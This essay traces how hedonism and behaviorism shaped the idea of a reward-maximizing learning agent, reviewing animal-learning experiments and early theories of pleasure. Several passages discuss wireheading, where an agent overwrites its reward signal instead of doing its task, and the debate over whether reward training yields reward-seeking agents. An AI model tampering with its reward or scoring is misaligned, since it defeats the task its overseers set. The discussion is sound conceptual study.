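# How behaviorism and hedonism shaped the idea of the reward-maximizing agent

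## What reward means in reinforcement learning, and what wireheading is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns from the consequences of its actions. The system does something, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and changes so that whatever it did before a high reward becomes more likely. Engineers have used this method to build programs that beat the best humans at backgammon and Go, and it is now a standard part of training large language models. Psychologists used the word "reward" about rats and pigeons for decades before computer scientists adopted it. Outside both fields, it means something nice that a person gets for doing well.

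*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, distinguishes the agent, which learns and chooses actions, from the environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. At each step the agent observes its situation and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new situation and returns a single number, the reward signal. An action can affect rewards that arrive much later, so a good agent sometimes has to accept a low reward now to get higher ones later. The agent is never shown the right action, whereas a supervised learning system trains on examples that include the correct answers. If an action earns a reward of 5, the agent can't tell from that number whether an untried action would have earned 9, so it has to explore.

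Sutton and Barto's first example is a program that learns tic-tac-toe. For every possible board position, it stores an estimate of its chance of winning from there. Positions it has already won start at 1, lost or drawn positions at 0, and all others at 0.5. On its turn, the program usually moves to the position with the highest estimate, but occasionally it picks another move at random. After each move chosen for its high estimate, it adjusts the estimate for the earlier position slightly toward the estimate for the later one. Over many games, these adjustments spread the effect of wins back to the estimates for opening positions.

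The numbers in that table are value estimates, which are learned predictions of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. The difference between what the program predicted and what it then found is a prediction error. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, which here is "usually move to the position with the highest number". Some systems don't keep a table and adjust the policy directly.

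This procedure doesn't require feeling, but the textbook describes it in terms of feeling and purpose. Sutton and Barto write that the agent's "sole objective" is to maximize its total reward over the long run. They liken high rewards to pleasure and low ones to pain, and value estimates to a more farsighted judgment of how pleased we are with our circumstances. They also warn that people get confused when they fail to separate the problem of reinforcement learning from the methods that solve it. "Maximize reward" states the problem, so engineers judge a solution by how well it does that. Whether the trained system itself aims at reward is a separate question, and the phrase "the agent's objective" makes it easy to confuse the two.

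### Three meanings of one word

"Reward" can refer to an event that feels good, an event that strengthens the behavior before it, or a goal that the learner pursues. Schultz (2015), in *Reward*, starts with the everyday idea, such as chocolate for good school marks or something that makes us happy, and finds it too loose for science. He instead separates emotion, learning, and approach and choice. Macmillan's *Reward Mechanisms of the Brain*, part of a psychology textbook, makes a similar division between liking, reinforcement and wanting. A 2024 review of research on attention, *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention*, also uses a similar division and attributes some historical confusion to how common the word is.

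The match is imperfect. Psychologists usually measure wanting by how hard an animal will work, or how much pain it will put up with, to get something. This is a looser standard than having a goal, because an animal can also work hard out of habit.

When a hungry rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet, all three meanings of "reward" normally apply at once. The pellet presumably tastes good, its arrival has made lever pressing more frequent, and the rat presses in order to get it. One word is adequate for all three unless an experimenter separates them.

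Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain. According to Macmillan's textbook, when a drug blocks dopamine in a region called the nucleus accumbens, rats still eat food that is in front of them and still make the lapping tongue movement that rats make when they taste sugar. But they stop working for food that is out of reach. The lapping is the only available sign of how pleasant the food is, and it suggests that the rats like the food as much as before. Drugs that raise dopamine in the same region make rats work harder for food without increasing this "liking" expression.

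An animal can also keep performing a reinforced behavior after the reward stops being its goal. Sutton and Barto describe a 1982 experiment in which the psychologist Adams let one group of rats earn food with 100 lever presses and another with 500, then made the pellets repellent to both groups by pairing them with a nauseating poison. When the rats returned to the lever, those with less training pressed far less than before. Those with more training pressed about as much as before, even though the food no longer appealed to them.

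Pressing the lever had never made the rats with less training ill, because they were poisoned away from it, so no bad consequence had weakened the pressing itself. On the usual reading, which some psychologists dispute, these rats knew that the lever led to pellets, had learned that pellets were now bad, and combined the two facts. Their behavior changed because the goal had changed, without any reinforcement of the new behavior.

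Pleasure is the hardest of the three to establish in a rat. Macmillan acknowledges that nobody can be sure other mammals enjoy their rewards, and researchers use tongue movements as a proxy for a feeling they cannot observe. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, also calls emotions difficult to investigate in animals. People can report their own feelings, and Schultz gives getting up for a crying baby for the fifth time, at five in the morning, as an example of reward without pleasure. A win changes the numbers in the tic-tac-toe program's table, which is all that reinforcement requires, and there is no reason to suppose that the program enjoys it.

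Not everyone accepts that wanting and liking are so separable. The 2025 review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's theory that genes specify certain things as goals, and that this one specification explains both why an animal works to get them and why it feels emotion when it succeeds. A single specification would be simpler to evolve than two, and the theory may well describe what usually happens in an intact animal. But it gives no reason to expect wanting and liking to occur together in a machine, where an engineer picks the reward number and a learning rule applies it.

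The reward signal is the number that a reinforcement learning system receives after acting and that its learning rule uses to change the system. Reinforcement is the strengthening of a behavior by what follows it, regardless of what the learner feels or wants, and a reinforcer is an event that has this effect. Sutton and Barto compare their reward to a signal inside the brain rather than to an object in the world, such as a pellet. An attractive object can set off this signal, but so can a memory or a hallucination, so the signal can in principle occur without the object it normally accompanies.

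### Hedonism and behaviorism

Two older doctrines lie behind this vocabulary. One is psychological hedonism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* defines as the claim that only pleasure or pain motivates us. (Ethical hedonism, the claim that only pleasure is good, is a separate view.) Jeremy Bentham gave the psychological claim its most famous statement in 1789, when he wrote that pain and pleasure were mankind's "two sovereign masters" and determined everything we do. There is also a weaker version, that the desire for pleasure often has some influence on behavior, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as true but not very interesting.

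The classic objection to hedonism comes from Joseph Butler and David Hume in the eighteenth century. A hungry person wants food, a vengeful person wants revenge, and some people want others to be happy, and none of these things is the person's own pleasure. The hedonist can answer that people want these things only because they expect pleasure from them, and would lose interest otherwise. A hedonist can explain any action this way, even that of a soldier who dies to save others, by supposing that the soldier briefly enjoyed feeling heroic. But as the encyclopedia points out, being able to give such an explanation is no reason to believe it, and a theory that can explain every case is hard to test.

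A similar dispute arises about machines. Suppose a robot has learned to pick up trash because its designers rewarded it for doing so. It might aim at clean floors, or it might aim at the reward signal and clean only as a means to it. If it would keep cleaning either way, we can't tell which aim it has by watching it clean.

Behaviorism, by contrast, in its full form holds that psychology is the science of behavior, not of mind, and that behavior needs no ultimate explanation in mental terms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For a strict behaviorist, food is a reinforcer for the rat because pressing becomes more frequent when food follows it, and the explanation doesn't need to include what the rat feels or wants.

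Reinforcement learning draws on both hedonism, which makes feeling the cause of everything a creature does, and behaviorism, which leaves feeling out. Edward Thorndike used satisfaction and discomfort to state the law of effect, the principle that satisfying results strengthen the responses they follow. B. F. Skinner kept the idea of strengthening but dropped the feelings. Harry Klopf, whose work in the 1970s helped revive trial-and-error learning in computer science, then proposed that single neurons seek pleasure. By then, hedonism had lost most of its standing elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on pleasure describes hedonistic explanations as prominent in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and widely rejected in the twentieth.

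The reward hypothesis continues the attempt to explain all motivation by one quantity. According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton claimed in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Replacing "number" with "pleasure" would bring this close to Bentham's view, although Sutton's claim does not mention feeling. In 2021 Sutton and three colleagues went further and proposed that maximizing reward is enough to account for abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects that proposal and finds a large overlap between it and radical behaviorism. Both comparisons seem fair, because the hypothesis reduces all goals to one quantity, as hedonism does, and leaves out experience, as behaviorism does.

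### Wireheading, and what is in dispute

Wireheading means obtaining reward by acting directly on the signal or its source, instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. The name refers to a wire in the head. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send electric current into certain parts of their own brains, which Macmillan's textbook describes as short-circuiting the natural reward system. The trash-collecting robot would be wireheading if it overwrote the score stored in its memory. If it emptied the bin onto the floor to collect the same trash twice, it would be cheating but not wireheading, because its score would still come from picking up trash.

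Wireheading is a behavior, distinct from the motive of seeking reward. A robot might stumble on a way to alter its score during training, get an enormous reward, and become more likely to do it again, without having aimed at the score. Another robot could care only about its score and still clean reliably for years because it can't access the memory that stores its score. In the strict sense, a reward-seeking agent would choose getting the reward signal without doing the task over doing the task without getting the signal. Identifying such an agent requires offering it that choice or finding another way to separate the signal from the task.

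Researchers disagree about whether training by reward tends to produce such agents. In slides for a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx explains that the question arises because theorists expect reward to be both a simple signal that updates the learner and the thing of basic value that the learner tries to achieve. It is not obvious that one thing can be both. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* favors the first role. It argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that agents trained with deep neural networks will not come to value the signal primarily and for its own sake. A contributor to the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* replies that this goes too far even for some simple learning methods, and asks for results that show which algorithms optimize reward.

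The word "reward" has long been associated with pleasure and desire, which may have led people to expect agents that want reward. The word still has those associations. *Reward as a facet of word meaning*, a 2025 study in which people rated 8,601 English words, characterizes reward as the satisfaction and enjoyment that follow a state of wanting. Whether the word shaped people's expectations is a separate question from whether the agents do want reward, because people could have taken the expectation from a metaphor and still be right about the machines.

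There are several kinds of evidence, each with limits. Applying results from animal experiments to programs requires a separate argument, since Sutton and Barto say their theory is not meant to model animal behavior in detail, and they doubt that an animal's brain contains a single master signal like the one number in their equations. The writings of psychologists and computer scientists show what they believed and which comparisons they made. These writings can reveal influence, where a later writer cites an earlier one or adopts the same wording, but they cannot show that a belief was correct. Mathematical results about learning rules hold whenever their assumptions do, though in practice those assumptions may never hold exactly. Studies of people have the advantage that participants can report whether something felt good and whether they wanted more of it. The most direct evidence comes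 from tests that give a trained system a chance to get the reward signal without doing the task. However, the results cover only the systems tested and the training they had, and a system that leaves the signal alone may never have learned that it could reach it.

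## What the animal learning experiments showed

### Thorndike's puzzle boxes

In the 1890s, much of what people believed about animal intelligence came from stories. The naturalist George Romanes had collected reports of cats that opened doors by jumping at the handle and pressing the latch with a paw, and concluded that the cats had reasoned about how doors work. Edward Thorndike thought such stories were a biased sample because, as he complained in *Animal Intelligence* (1911), nobody writes to a professor about the thousands of cats that sit and yowl. He wanted to watch ordinary animals face the same problem many times, so he shut them in boxes and timed how long they took to get out.

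The work first appeared in 1898 and covered twelve cats, three dogs and a number of chicks. Most of the cats' boxes were about 20 inches long and 12 inches high, with food visible outside. In the simpler boxes, a single act opened the door. The cat had to claw at a wire loop in box A, turn a wooden button in box C and press a lever in box I. Box K required three separate acts.

On its first trial, a hungry cat usually squeezed, clawed and bit at everything it could reach, sometimes for eight or ten minutes without a break, until it happened to catch the loop or the button. Thorndike later put the cat back and timed it again. Cat 12 took 160 seconds to get out of box A on its first trial. Its next four trials took 30, 90, 60 and 15 seconds, and by the 24th trial it needed only 7.

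Thorndike argued that the cats were not reasoning because this decline was gradual. If a cat had suddenly understood the loop, it should have gone straight to it on every later trial, and its times should have dropped at once and stayed low. In scores of records, he found no such drop for any complicated act. Two cats got out of a box with a thumb latch several times and then failed to get out again, which is hard to explain if they had ever worked out what the latch did. He took the slow curves to represent "the wearing smooth of a path in the brain".

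Thorndike's results are good evidence about how his cats learned, but weaker evidence about what a cat can understand. In one box the string ran outside, where the cat couldn't see it, so even a clever cat would have had little to reason from. Thorndike also accepted that a cat might learn a very simple act in one trial without reasoning, so only sudden success on a hard box could have counted as evidence of reasoning. His design looks simple, but it included several controls, as Clark (2019) describes in *Comparative Psychology and the Objectification of Mind*.

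Box Z had no latch. Thorndike opened the door whenever the cat licked itself or, for other cats, scratched itself. Licking has nothing to do with opening a door, but the cats came to do it as soon as they were put in the box. The lick then shrank to a quick turn of the head with one or two movements of the tongue. If Thorndike didn't open the door after one of these feeble licks, the cat didn't immediately lick again, whereas a cat that failed to open a latch would try again at once. Thorndike said he didn't know why.

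Thorndike stated the general principle in 1911 and called it the law of effect. When an animal responds to a situation in several ways, satisfaction during or soon after a response makes that response "more firmly connected with the situation", and so more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. By satisfaction he meant a state that the animal does nothing to avoid and often tries to keep, so an observer could identify it from behavior. The law holds "other things being equal", and one of those things is attention. A cat that happens to push the button with its nose while clawing somewhere else will learn less from its success.

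Timing mattered too. Thorndike described four hypothetical boxes in which turning a button opens the door after 1, 5, 50 or 500 seconds. He expected a cat to learn fastest in the first box and almost certainly never to learn in the last. By the time the last door opens, the cat has done hundreds of other things since turning the button, and the food follows those more closely.

According to the law, the connection runs from the situation to the response, and the food strengthens this connection without becoming part of it. A cat could therefore become perfect at pulling the loop without expecting any fish, because the sight of the box would be enough to set off the pull. If the fish became disgusting to the cat, the cat should still pull the loop as before, at least until it had eaten some of the disgusting fish after a pull. Psychologists later ran this kind of experiment with rats.

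### Skinner's chamber and the superstitious pigeons

Thorndike's method produced one number per trial, and someone had to put the cat back in the box each time. Skinner's *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938) introduced a more convenient arrangement. A rat is kept in a closed chamber with a lever that can release a food pellet when pressed. The rat can press the lever repeatedly, whenever it likes, so the experimenter measures how often it does. Skinner called such behavior operant because it operates on the environment.

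At first Skinner either rewarded every press or rewarded none. He made his own pellets, and one Saturday afternoon, when he was running out, he asked himself why every press needed one, according to *Schedules of Reinforcement* (2015), the B. F. Skinner Foundation's reissue of his book with Charles Ferster. He began to reward a press only once a minute. This was the first fixed-interval schedule, in which a press earns food only if a set time has passed since the last food. On a one-minute schedule, a rat can earn at most 60 pellets an hour, whether it presses 60 times with perfect timing or 2,000 times.

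Animals on such schedules press far more than they need to. They learn something about the timing, since they tend to pause after eating and then press faster as the next food comes due, but most of the presses in that final burst earn nothing. An animal without a perfect clock has some reason to press early, so the wasted presses don't prove that it isn't trying to get food. However, a high rate of pressing is poor evidence that the animal has worked out what it must do to get food.

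In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner removed the requirement that an animal do something to get food. He kept eight pigeons at 75 percent of their normal weight. For a few minutes each day, a clock swung a food hopper into the cage for five seconds at regular intervals, usually every 15 seconds, regardless of what the bird was doing. Six of the eight developed rituals so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements toward the floor.

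Skinner argued that each bird happened to be doing something when the hopper appeared, and the food made it do that thing more. The bird was then more likely to be doing the same thing when the hopper came again, which strengthened the habit further. He compared this behavior to that of a bowler who twists an arm and shoulder after releasing the ball. The bird behaves as if its turning caused the food, but on Skinner's account it doesn't need to believe this, because food arriving soon after the turn is enough to reinforce the turning.

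Another bird developed a hop from side to side when food came once a minute. It typically waited 10 to 20 seconds after eating and then hopped rapidly until the food came, as a pigeon does when it has to earn its food once a minute. After Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it more or less quit. If it was hopping in order to eat, it was very slow to learn that hopping didn't work. But food had never closely followed most of its hops, so it had little evidence that anything had changed.

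Skinner's explanation of the rituals has not held up well. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the study and recorded what the birds did throughout the interval between feedings. Soon after food, the birds did various things, but as the next feeding approached, they settled into much the same behavior, pecking. If food strengthened whatever each bird happened to be doing just before it arrived, the birds' behavior should have varied more at that point.

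Timberlake and Lucas (1985) later compared Skinner's account with a rival called stimulus substitution, in which a pigeon comes to treat whatever signals grain as though it were grain, and so it pecks. The pecking would come from the way pigeons naturally deal with food, without any accidental reward. On either account, food that arrives on a timer can produce a lot of vigorous, regular behavior that does nothing to bring the food. An observer who saw only the behavior might easily conclude that the bird was working for the food.

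### Rats that learned a maze without food

Thorndike and Skinner usually provided food from the start of training, which makes it hard to tell whether an animal needs the reward to learn, or learns anyway and needs the reward as a reason to act. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tried to separate these possibilities in 1930.

Their experiment grew out of a dispute about what an animal learns in a maze. As Dolan and Dayan recount in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), many psychologists compared the learner to a telephone switchboard, with experience strengthening the connections between incoming signals and movements. The law of effect fits this picture, but Tolman thought the picture left out most of what a rat knows about its surroundings.

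Tolman and Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day and counted errors, meaning turns into blind alleys. The first group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. The second never found food and improved only a little. The third found no food for ten days and performed much like the second group, then found food on day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, from day 12 on the third group did as well as the first. Ormrod (2008) reports that it did better.

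Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the first ten days but had no reason to use what they knew until there was food at the end of the maze. Psychologists call this latent learning. Each rat ran once a day, so the rats improved after only one meal in the maze. If food worked only by strengthening the turns that came before it, that meal should have helped about as much as the first meal helped the always-fed rats, who needed many more days to reach the same level. The rats were also still making wrong turns on day 11, so the food followed some wrong turns as well as right ones.

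It is less clear that the rats learned without any reward. Even the rats that never found food made somewhat fewer errors as the days passed. The review *Tell me why* suggests that getting out of the maze was a small reward. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) examined 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found that they often overstated the result. Jensen considers it wrong to say that the experiment proved reinforcement unnecessary for learning, or that a map in the rat's head is the only possible explanation.

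Jensen's objection seems right, but it doesn't explain why errors fell so sharply on day 12. Leaving the maze may have reinforced the correct route a little each day, but the rats still made many errors until they found food. A behaviorist can say that food increased their motivation to do something they had already learned, but this concedes that reward can change how an animal uses its knowledge, as well as what it learns.

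A rat can know that a certain turn leads to the end of the maze, and that the end now has food in it, without having anything like a map, so the idea of a map needs separate evidence. Tolman and two colleagues reported in 1946 that rats could take a shortcut toward food when the usual path was blocked, which would suggest that they knew where the food was, not just which turns to make. Duvelle and Grieves, in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, pooled the later attempts to reproduce this result and found that it replicates poorly, with little evidence for shortcuts.

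### Spoiling the reward

Tolman and Honzik changed behavior by adding a reward. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson instead trained rats to press a lever for food and then made the food unattractive. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains why this test is useful. A change in how much a rat likes the food should directly affect its pressing only if the rat knows that pressing brings the food and takes into account how much it wants the food now.

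Adams and Dickinson first let hungry rats press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and repeated this until the rats ate far fewer pellets. Comparison rats also received pellets and were made ill, but never close together, so they had no reason to associate the illness with the pellets. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything.

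The last step matters because the rats got no pellets during the test. If the lever had still delivered them, the rats would have pressed, tasted something revolting, and pressed less the next time. The law of effect already predicts this, because discomfort weakens whatever response it follows. Without pellets, the rats could only go by what they already knew. Those that had learned to dislike the pellets still pressed less, so they had been pressing at least partly to get them.

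Adams's 1982 experiment, described earlier, limits this conclusion. Rats that had made 500 rewarded presses instead of 100 kept pressing for pellets that now repelled them. Thorndike's account works well for these rats. Seeing the lever was enough to make them press, whatever they now thought of the pellets.

Psychologists now call lever pressing goal-directed if it depends on the current value of the outcome, and a habit if it persists regardless of that value. Bouton's 2021 review, *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains the difference in terms of memory, with the animal keeping the goal in mind during a goal-directed action but not during a habit. Bouton also describes findings in which a new setting or an unexpected reward made a habitual behavior goal-directed again, so extended practice seems to suppress the rat's knowledge of what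 pressing the lever produces without erasing it.

In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats with earlier exposure to amphetamine kept pressing a lever for food even after researchers had paired the food with nausea. But they checked the food tray less often than rats that still liked the food. This showed that they wanted the food less, so a failure to learn to dislike it doesn't explain their "habitual" pressing. The researchers then let the lever deliver the nauseating food again. Rats given only a saline injection soon pressed less, as the law of effect predicts. Rats given a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor kept pressing at about the same rate as rats that still liked the food.

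This makes it misleading to ask whether a rat is working for food. The same rat can, within minutes, do one thing because of what it expects to get and another out of habit. De Wit and colleagues also cite studies in which damage to different parts of a rodent's brain separately disrupted goal-directed and habitual control, which would be hard to explain if they were the same process.

### How well the shift to habit replicates

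Many accounts of this research say that animals pursue a goal at first but act from habit after enough practice. A 2021 experiment with mice, *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, gives this some support. Two levers produced different rewards, and the researchers devalued one reward. Mice with short training then pressed less, but only on the lever for the devalued reward. Mice with extended training showed no significant drop. Having two levers helps rule out tiredness or illness as the cause of the drop in the briefly trained mice, because either should have reduced pressing on both levers.

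Other animals have stayed goal-directed even after long training. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, a 2022 study, trained rats to press a lever for alcohol for 50 sessions and then for at least 100. At both points, rats that had just had free access to alcohol pressed less. Some rats became less sensitive to this free access over time and others became more sensitive, but on average there was no significant change. The reward schedule may be one reason. These rats received a reward for every third press on average, so pressing more earned them more alcohol. On a fixed-interval schedule, most extra presses make no difference, which might make it easier for an animal to lose track of the link between pressing and reward.

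The effect has been even harder to find in people. The best-known positive result is from Tricomi and colleagues (2009), who taught 31 people to press keys for two kinds of snack. After one or three days of training, each person ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed. People with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, but those with three days kept pressing, which looks just like what Adams found in rats.

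De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by giving people more practice, and failed every time. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 2 training trials with each signal and others had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students that it would receive no more shocks, and checked whether they still pressed the pedal for that side. The students with more training were no worse at holding back. Thirty-three trials may be too few to produce a habit, but two of the other attempts used larger groups and essentially the same snack task as Tricomi and colleagues.

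Two later teams, led by Pool and Gera, also failed to reproduce the snack result, one at several sites and the other in a brain scanner like the original. In both studies, most participants kept pressing for the snack they had filled up on, whether they had trained for one day or three. Both teams suggested that the task produces habits within one day, so extra training adds little.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, proposed instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it during the test, so they could press to save some for later, to do well in the experiment, or because they were bored. The researchers used money rather than snacks, and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participant money. Of 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Extra training again made no difference,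 but this time most people stopped pressing for the devalued outcome. Those who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The team reanalyzed the data from Pool and Gera and found that habit-like pressing there also depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

This is a serious problem for the claim that one day of snack training creates a habit. A habit is supposed to grow with repetition, so it would be strange for it to reach full strength on the first day. The money task has a weakness too, because people who know that a key now costs them money have a good reason to concentrate, which could hide a habit that would appear when they were less careful. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues themselves doubt that tasks like this can detect habits in people, because nothing in the tasks interferes with deliberate control.

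Researchers have tried other methods, with mixed results. One is to change the task so that pressing no longer makes the reward more likely. People who press to get the reward should then slow down, while those who press out of habit should continue. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) used this method and found no effect of extra training, even in a larger follow-up. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) found that repeating actions made them feel more automatic but did not make them harder to change. It adds that the overtraining effect doesn't always replicate in animals either.

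Some experiments have had positive results. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people who had to respond very quickly fell back on a practiced response that was no longer correct, but chose correctly when they had more time. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reported an overtraining effect with a task meant to let people relax their control without being rushed. Habits in ordinary life take weeks or months to form, and *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), which also reports success, argues that earlier laboratory training was too short and too concentrated.

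The evidence that habits differ from goal-directed actions is stronger than the evidence for the rule about how practice turns one into the other. Adams's result has been repeated in other animals, but it is not a general law that 500 presses make a habit and 100 don't. The schedule, the kind of reward, how much attention the task gets and the individual animal all seem to matter. We don't need to know when rats and people switch to conclude that they sometimes act for an outcome and sometimes repeat what worked before without regard to it.

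### What the animal wants from the pellet

The animal experiments measured behavior, not pleasure. Thorndike timed escapes, Skinner counted responses, Tolman and Honzik counted wrong turns, and Adams and Dickinson counted presses. A rat may well enjoy its pellet, but we can't tell from the number of presses whether it does. Researchers could ask only human participants about pleasure. In Gera's experiment, people rated how pleasant the snacks were before and after eating their fill, and those whose ratings fell less also tended to keep pressing. This links pleasure to pressing in people, but finding the link required a separate set of ratings to compare with the presses.

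The devaluation test also doesn't show what a goal-directed rat wants. The rat might want the pellet itself, or it might press for the pellet only to get the good taste or some brain signal that the pellet normally triggers. Making the pellet nauseating spoils all three, so the rat should press less whichever it wants. Butler and Hume had much the same difficulty with the hedonist. To find out whether the rat would choose the signal over the food, an experimenter has to offer the signal without the food, for instance through a wire in the rat's brain.

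## What psychologists wrote about pleasure and reinforcement

Bentham's hedonism was a theory about motives. It could explain why someone who knows where the jam is goes to the cupboard, but not how a creature that knows nothing about its surroundings learns what to do. In the nineteenth century, the British writers Herbert Spencer and Alexander Bain proposed that pleasure also changes the nervous system, so that a movement that happened to succeed comes more easily the next time.

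*The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* (Postman, 1947) describes these theories as combining three traditions. Associationist philosophers had explained the mind by connections between ideas, and hedonists had explained action by pleasure and pain. Evolutionary theory then raised the question of how an animal picks out useful responses from everything it could do, and how it keeps them. The two older traditions offered a possible answer, which was that the animal picks out responses that bring pleasure and keeps them through association.

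In Spencer's version, an animal in difficulty moves more or less at random because nervous energy is spreading all over its body. One of these movements happens to bring food. Pleasure follows at once, along with a surge of nervous energy toward the organs the animal is using, and the surge makes the channels it flows through more permeable. When the same difficulty recurs, more of the energy flows through these channels and less spreads elsewhere. After enough repetitions, the animal makes the right movement directly.

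Bain similarly held that pleasure raises the body's vital energy and so strengthens the movement under way, while pain lowers it and blocks the movement. He added that over a few repetitions the felt pleasure builds a connection to the movement, so that the idea of the pleasure alone can later set the movement off.

Under either theory, pleasure would not help an animal that enjoyed what was bad for it. Spencer argued that natural selection had made pleasant things mostly beneficial and unpleasant things mostly harmful. William James argued from the same match that pleasure must affect behavior somehow. If it had no effect, he saw no reason why burning oneself shouldn't feel delightful and breathing feel like agony. This is a decent argument that pleasure does something, but it doesn't show which of Bain's two roles pleasure has, because natural selection would have favored the match in either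 case.

Spencer and Bain's physiology was guesswork. Postman points out that there was no evidence that pleasure goes with more nervous activity and pain with less, and intense pain may well go with more. He thought their theory was really that feelings move muscles, and that they added the nerve channels to make it look mechanical.

### Thorndike's satisfied neurons

Thorndike kept the language of feeling when he stated the law of effect in 1911, but he defined satisfaction by what an animal does to reach and keep a state. This definition still relied heavily on the idea of wanting, since an animal that acts to attain something is pursuing it in at least a loose sense. An experimenter can check separately whether animals seek or keep a state and whether that state strengthens the response before it. The law connects the two, and it would have been false if animals had sought some states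 that didn't strengthen the responses before them.

Thorndike did not think satisfaction was always good for an animal. He listed excitement, overeating and drunkenness among the strongest satisfiers for humans, and noted that some very useful conditions leave an animal indifferent or even annoy it. Spencer's match between the pleasant and the beneficial was only rough, and Thorndike tried to explain the exceptions in terms of single neurons.

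Thorndike supposed that learning changes the synapses, the points where one neuron meets another. He called the strength of a connection its "intimacy" and admitted that he didn't know what it physically consisted of. A neuron also has to take in food, get rid of waste and conduct impulses. He provisionally hypothesized that each neuron keeps the connections that help these processes and weakens those that hinder them. On this hypothesis, an animal will tend to repeat whatever it was doing when its neurons fared well.

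On this hypothesis, learning primarily benefits the neurons. It benefits the animal only to the extent that its body is built so that the neurons do well when the animal does. Thorndike used this to explain morphine addiction. Morphine harms the body but briefly benefits the neurons, so the habit forms. He also gave examples of the reverse. Exercise helps a freezing animal and quinine helps a feverish one, but neither immediately benefits the neurons, so something else has to induce them to permit it.

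Thorndike's account of addiction is thin, because he offered no measurement of how neurons fare under morphine, but it has the main parts of a theory of wireheading, forty years before Olds and Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains. In his theory, a local process drives learning. It normally accompanies things that are good for the animal, but a drug can trigger it without them. Thorndike wrote that an animal's learning "is an instinct of its neurones", a fixed rule that they follow without having learned it. The addict takes morphine because taking it has strengthened the connections that lead to taking it, not to please any neurons, so something close to wireheading happens without a reward-seeking agent.

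Thorndike's own language was less careful. He called neurons the body's "ruling class" and wrote that they choose their immediate advantage. In the 1970s, Klopf said outright that neurons seek pleasure.

### Pleasure in the past and pleasure in the future

The law of effect concerns satisfaction that an animal has already had. Leonard Troland, a Harvard psychologist, built on this law in a chapter on motivation for *Psychologies of 1930*, by Adler, Bentley and colleagues (1930). He called his theory a "hedonism of the past" because it held that a choice depends on how much pleasure has accompanied each option before. Earlier hedonists had said that people act for the pleasure they expect, or because of the pleasure they feel now.

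His theory starts with the senses. Some receptors respond to signs of benefit, such as a sweet taste, and others to signs of harm, such as those for pain. Signals of benefit raise the conductance of whatever pathways are active in the cortex at the time, meaning that nerve currents will pass through them more easily in future. Signals of harm lower it. Troland then proposed that pleasantness at any moment is proportional to how fast this conductance is rising:

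a = k × dc/dt

Here a is pleasantness, which is negative when the experience is unpleasant, c is the average conductance of the active pathways, and k is a constant. Adding up the pleasantness over a period gives

A = k × (c at the end − c at the start)

The total pleasure that has accompanied a way of acting therefore measures how much stronger the tendency to act that way has become. Repeating an established habit should bring less and less pleasure, because its conductance is approaching a limit. Nobody could measure cortical conductance in 1930, so the equations, though precise, were a guess.

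Suppose someone has had a hundred good lunches at one café and none at the café next door, and then hears that the first café's cook has left. If people act for the pleasure they expect, this person should now go next door. On Troland's theory, the tendency to go to the first café should persist until some bad lunches weaken it. Troland accepted that past pleasures could lead people to make choices that were unpleasant at the time and had no prospect of later benefit. He thought this explained the behavior of both Joan of Arc and Edgar Allan Poe.

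William McDougall, who believed that striving toward goals was basic to all mental life, wrote another chapter in the same volume. In the version that appears in his book *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, he labeled both Thorndike's and Troland's views a hedonism of the past. He complained that their theory gave pleasure a role but was still purely mechanical, because nothing in it depended on foresight.

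McDougall didn't accept forward-looking hedonism either. He argued that people sometimes do things they clearly expect to bring more pain than pleasure, and that most animals are unlikely to foresee pleasures at all. He thought instead that we strive for food, a mate or revenge, and feel pleasure when the striving goes well. He and Troland disagreed about what moves people, but they distinguished between past and future pleasure in the same way.

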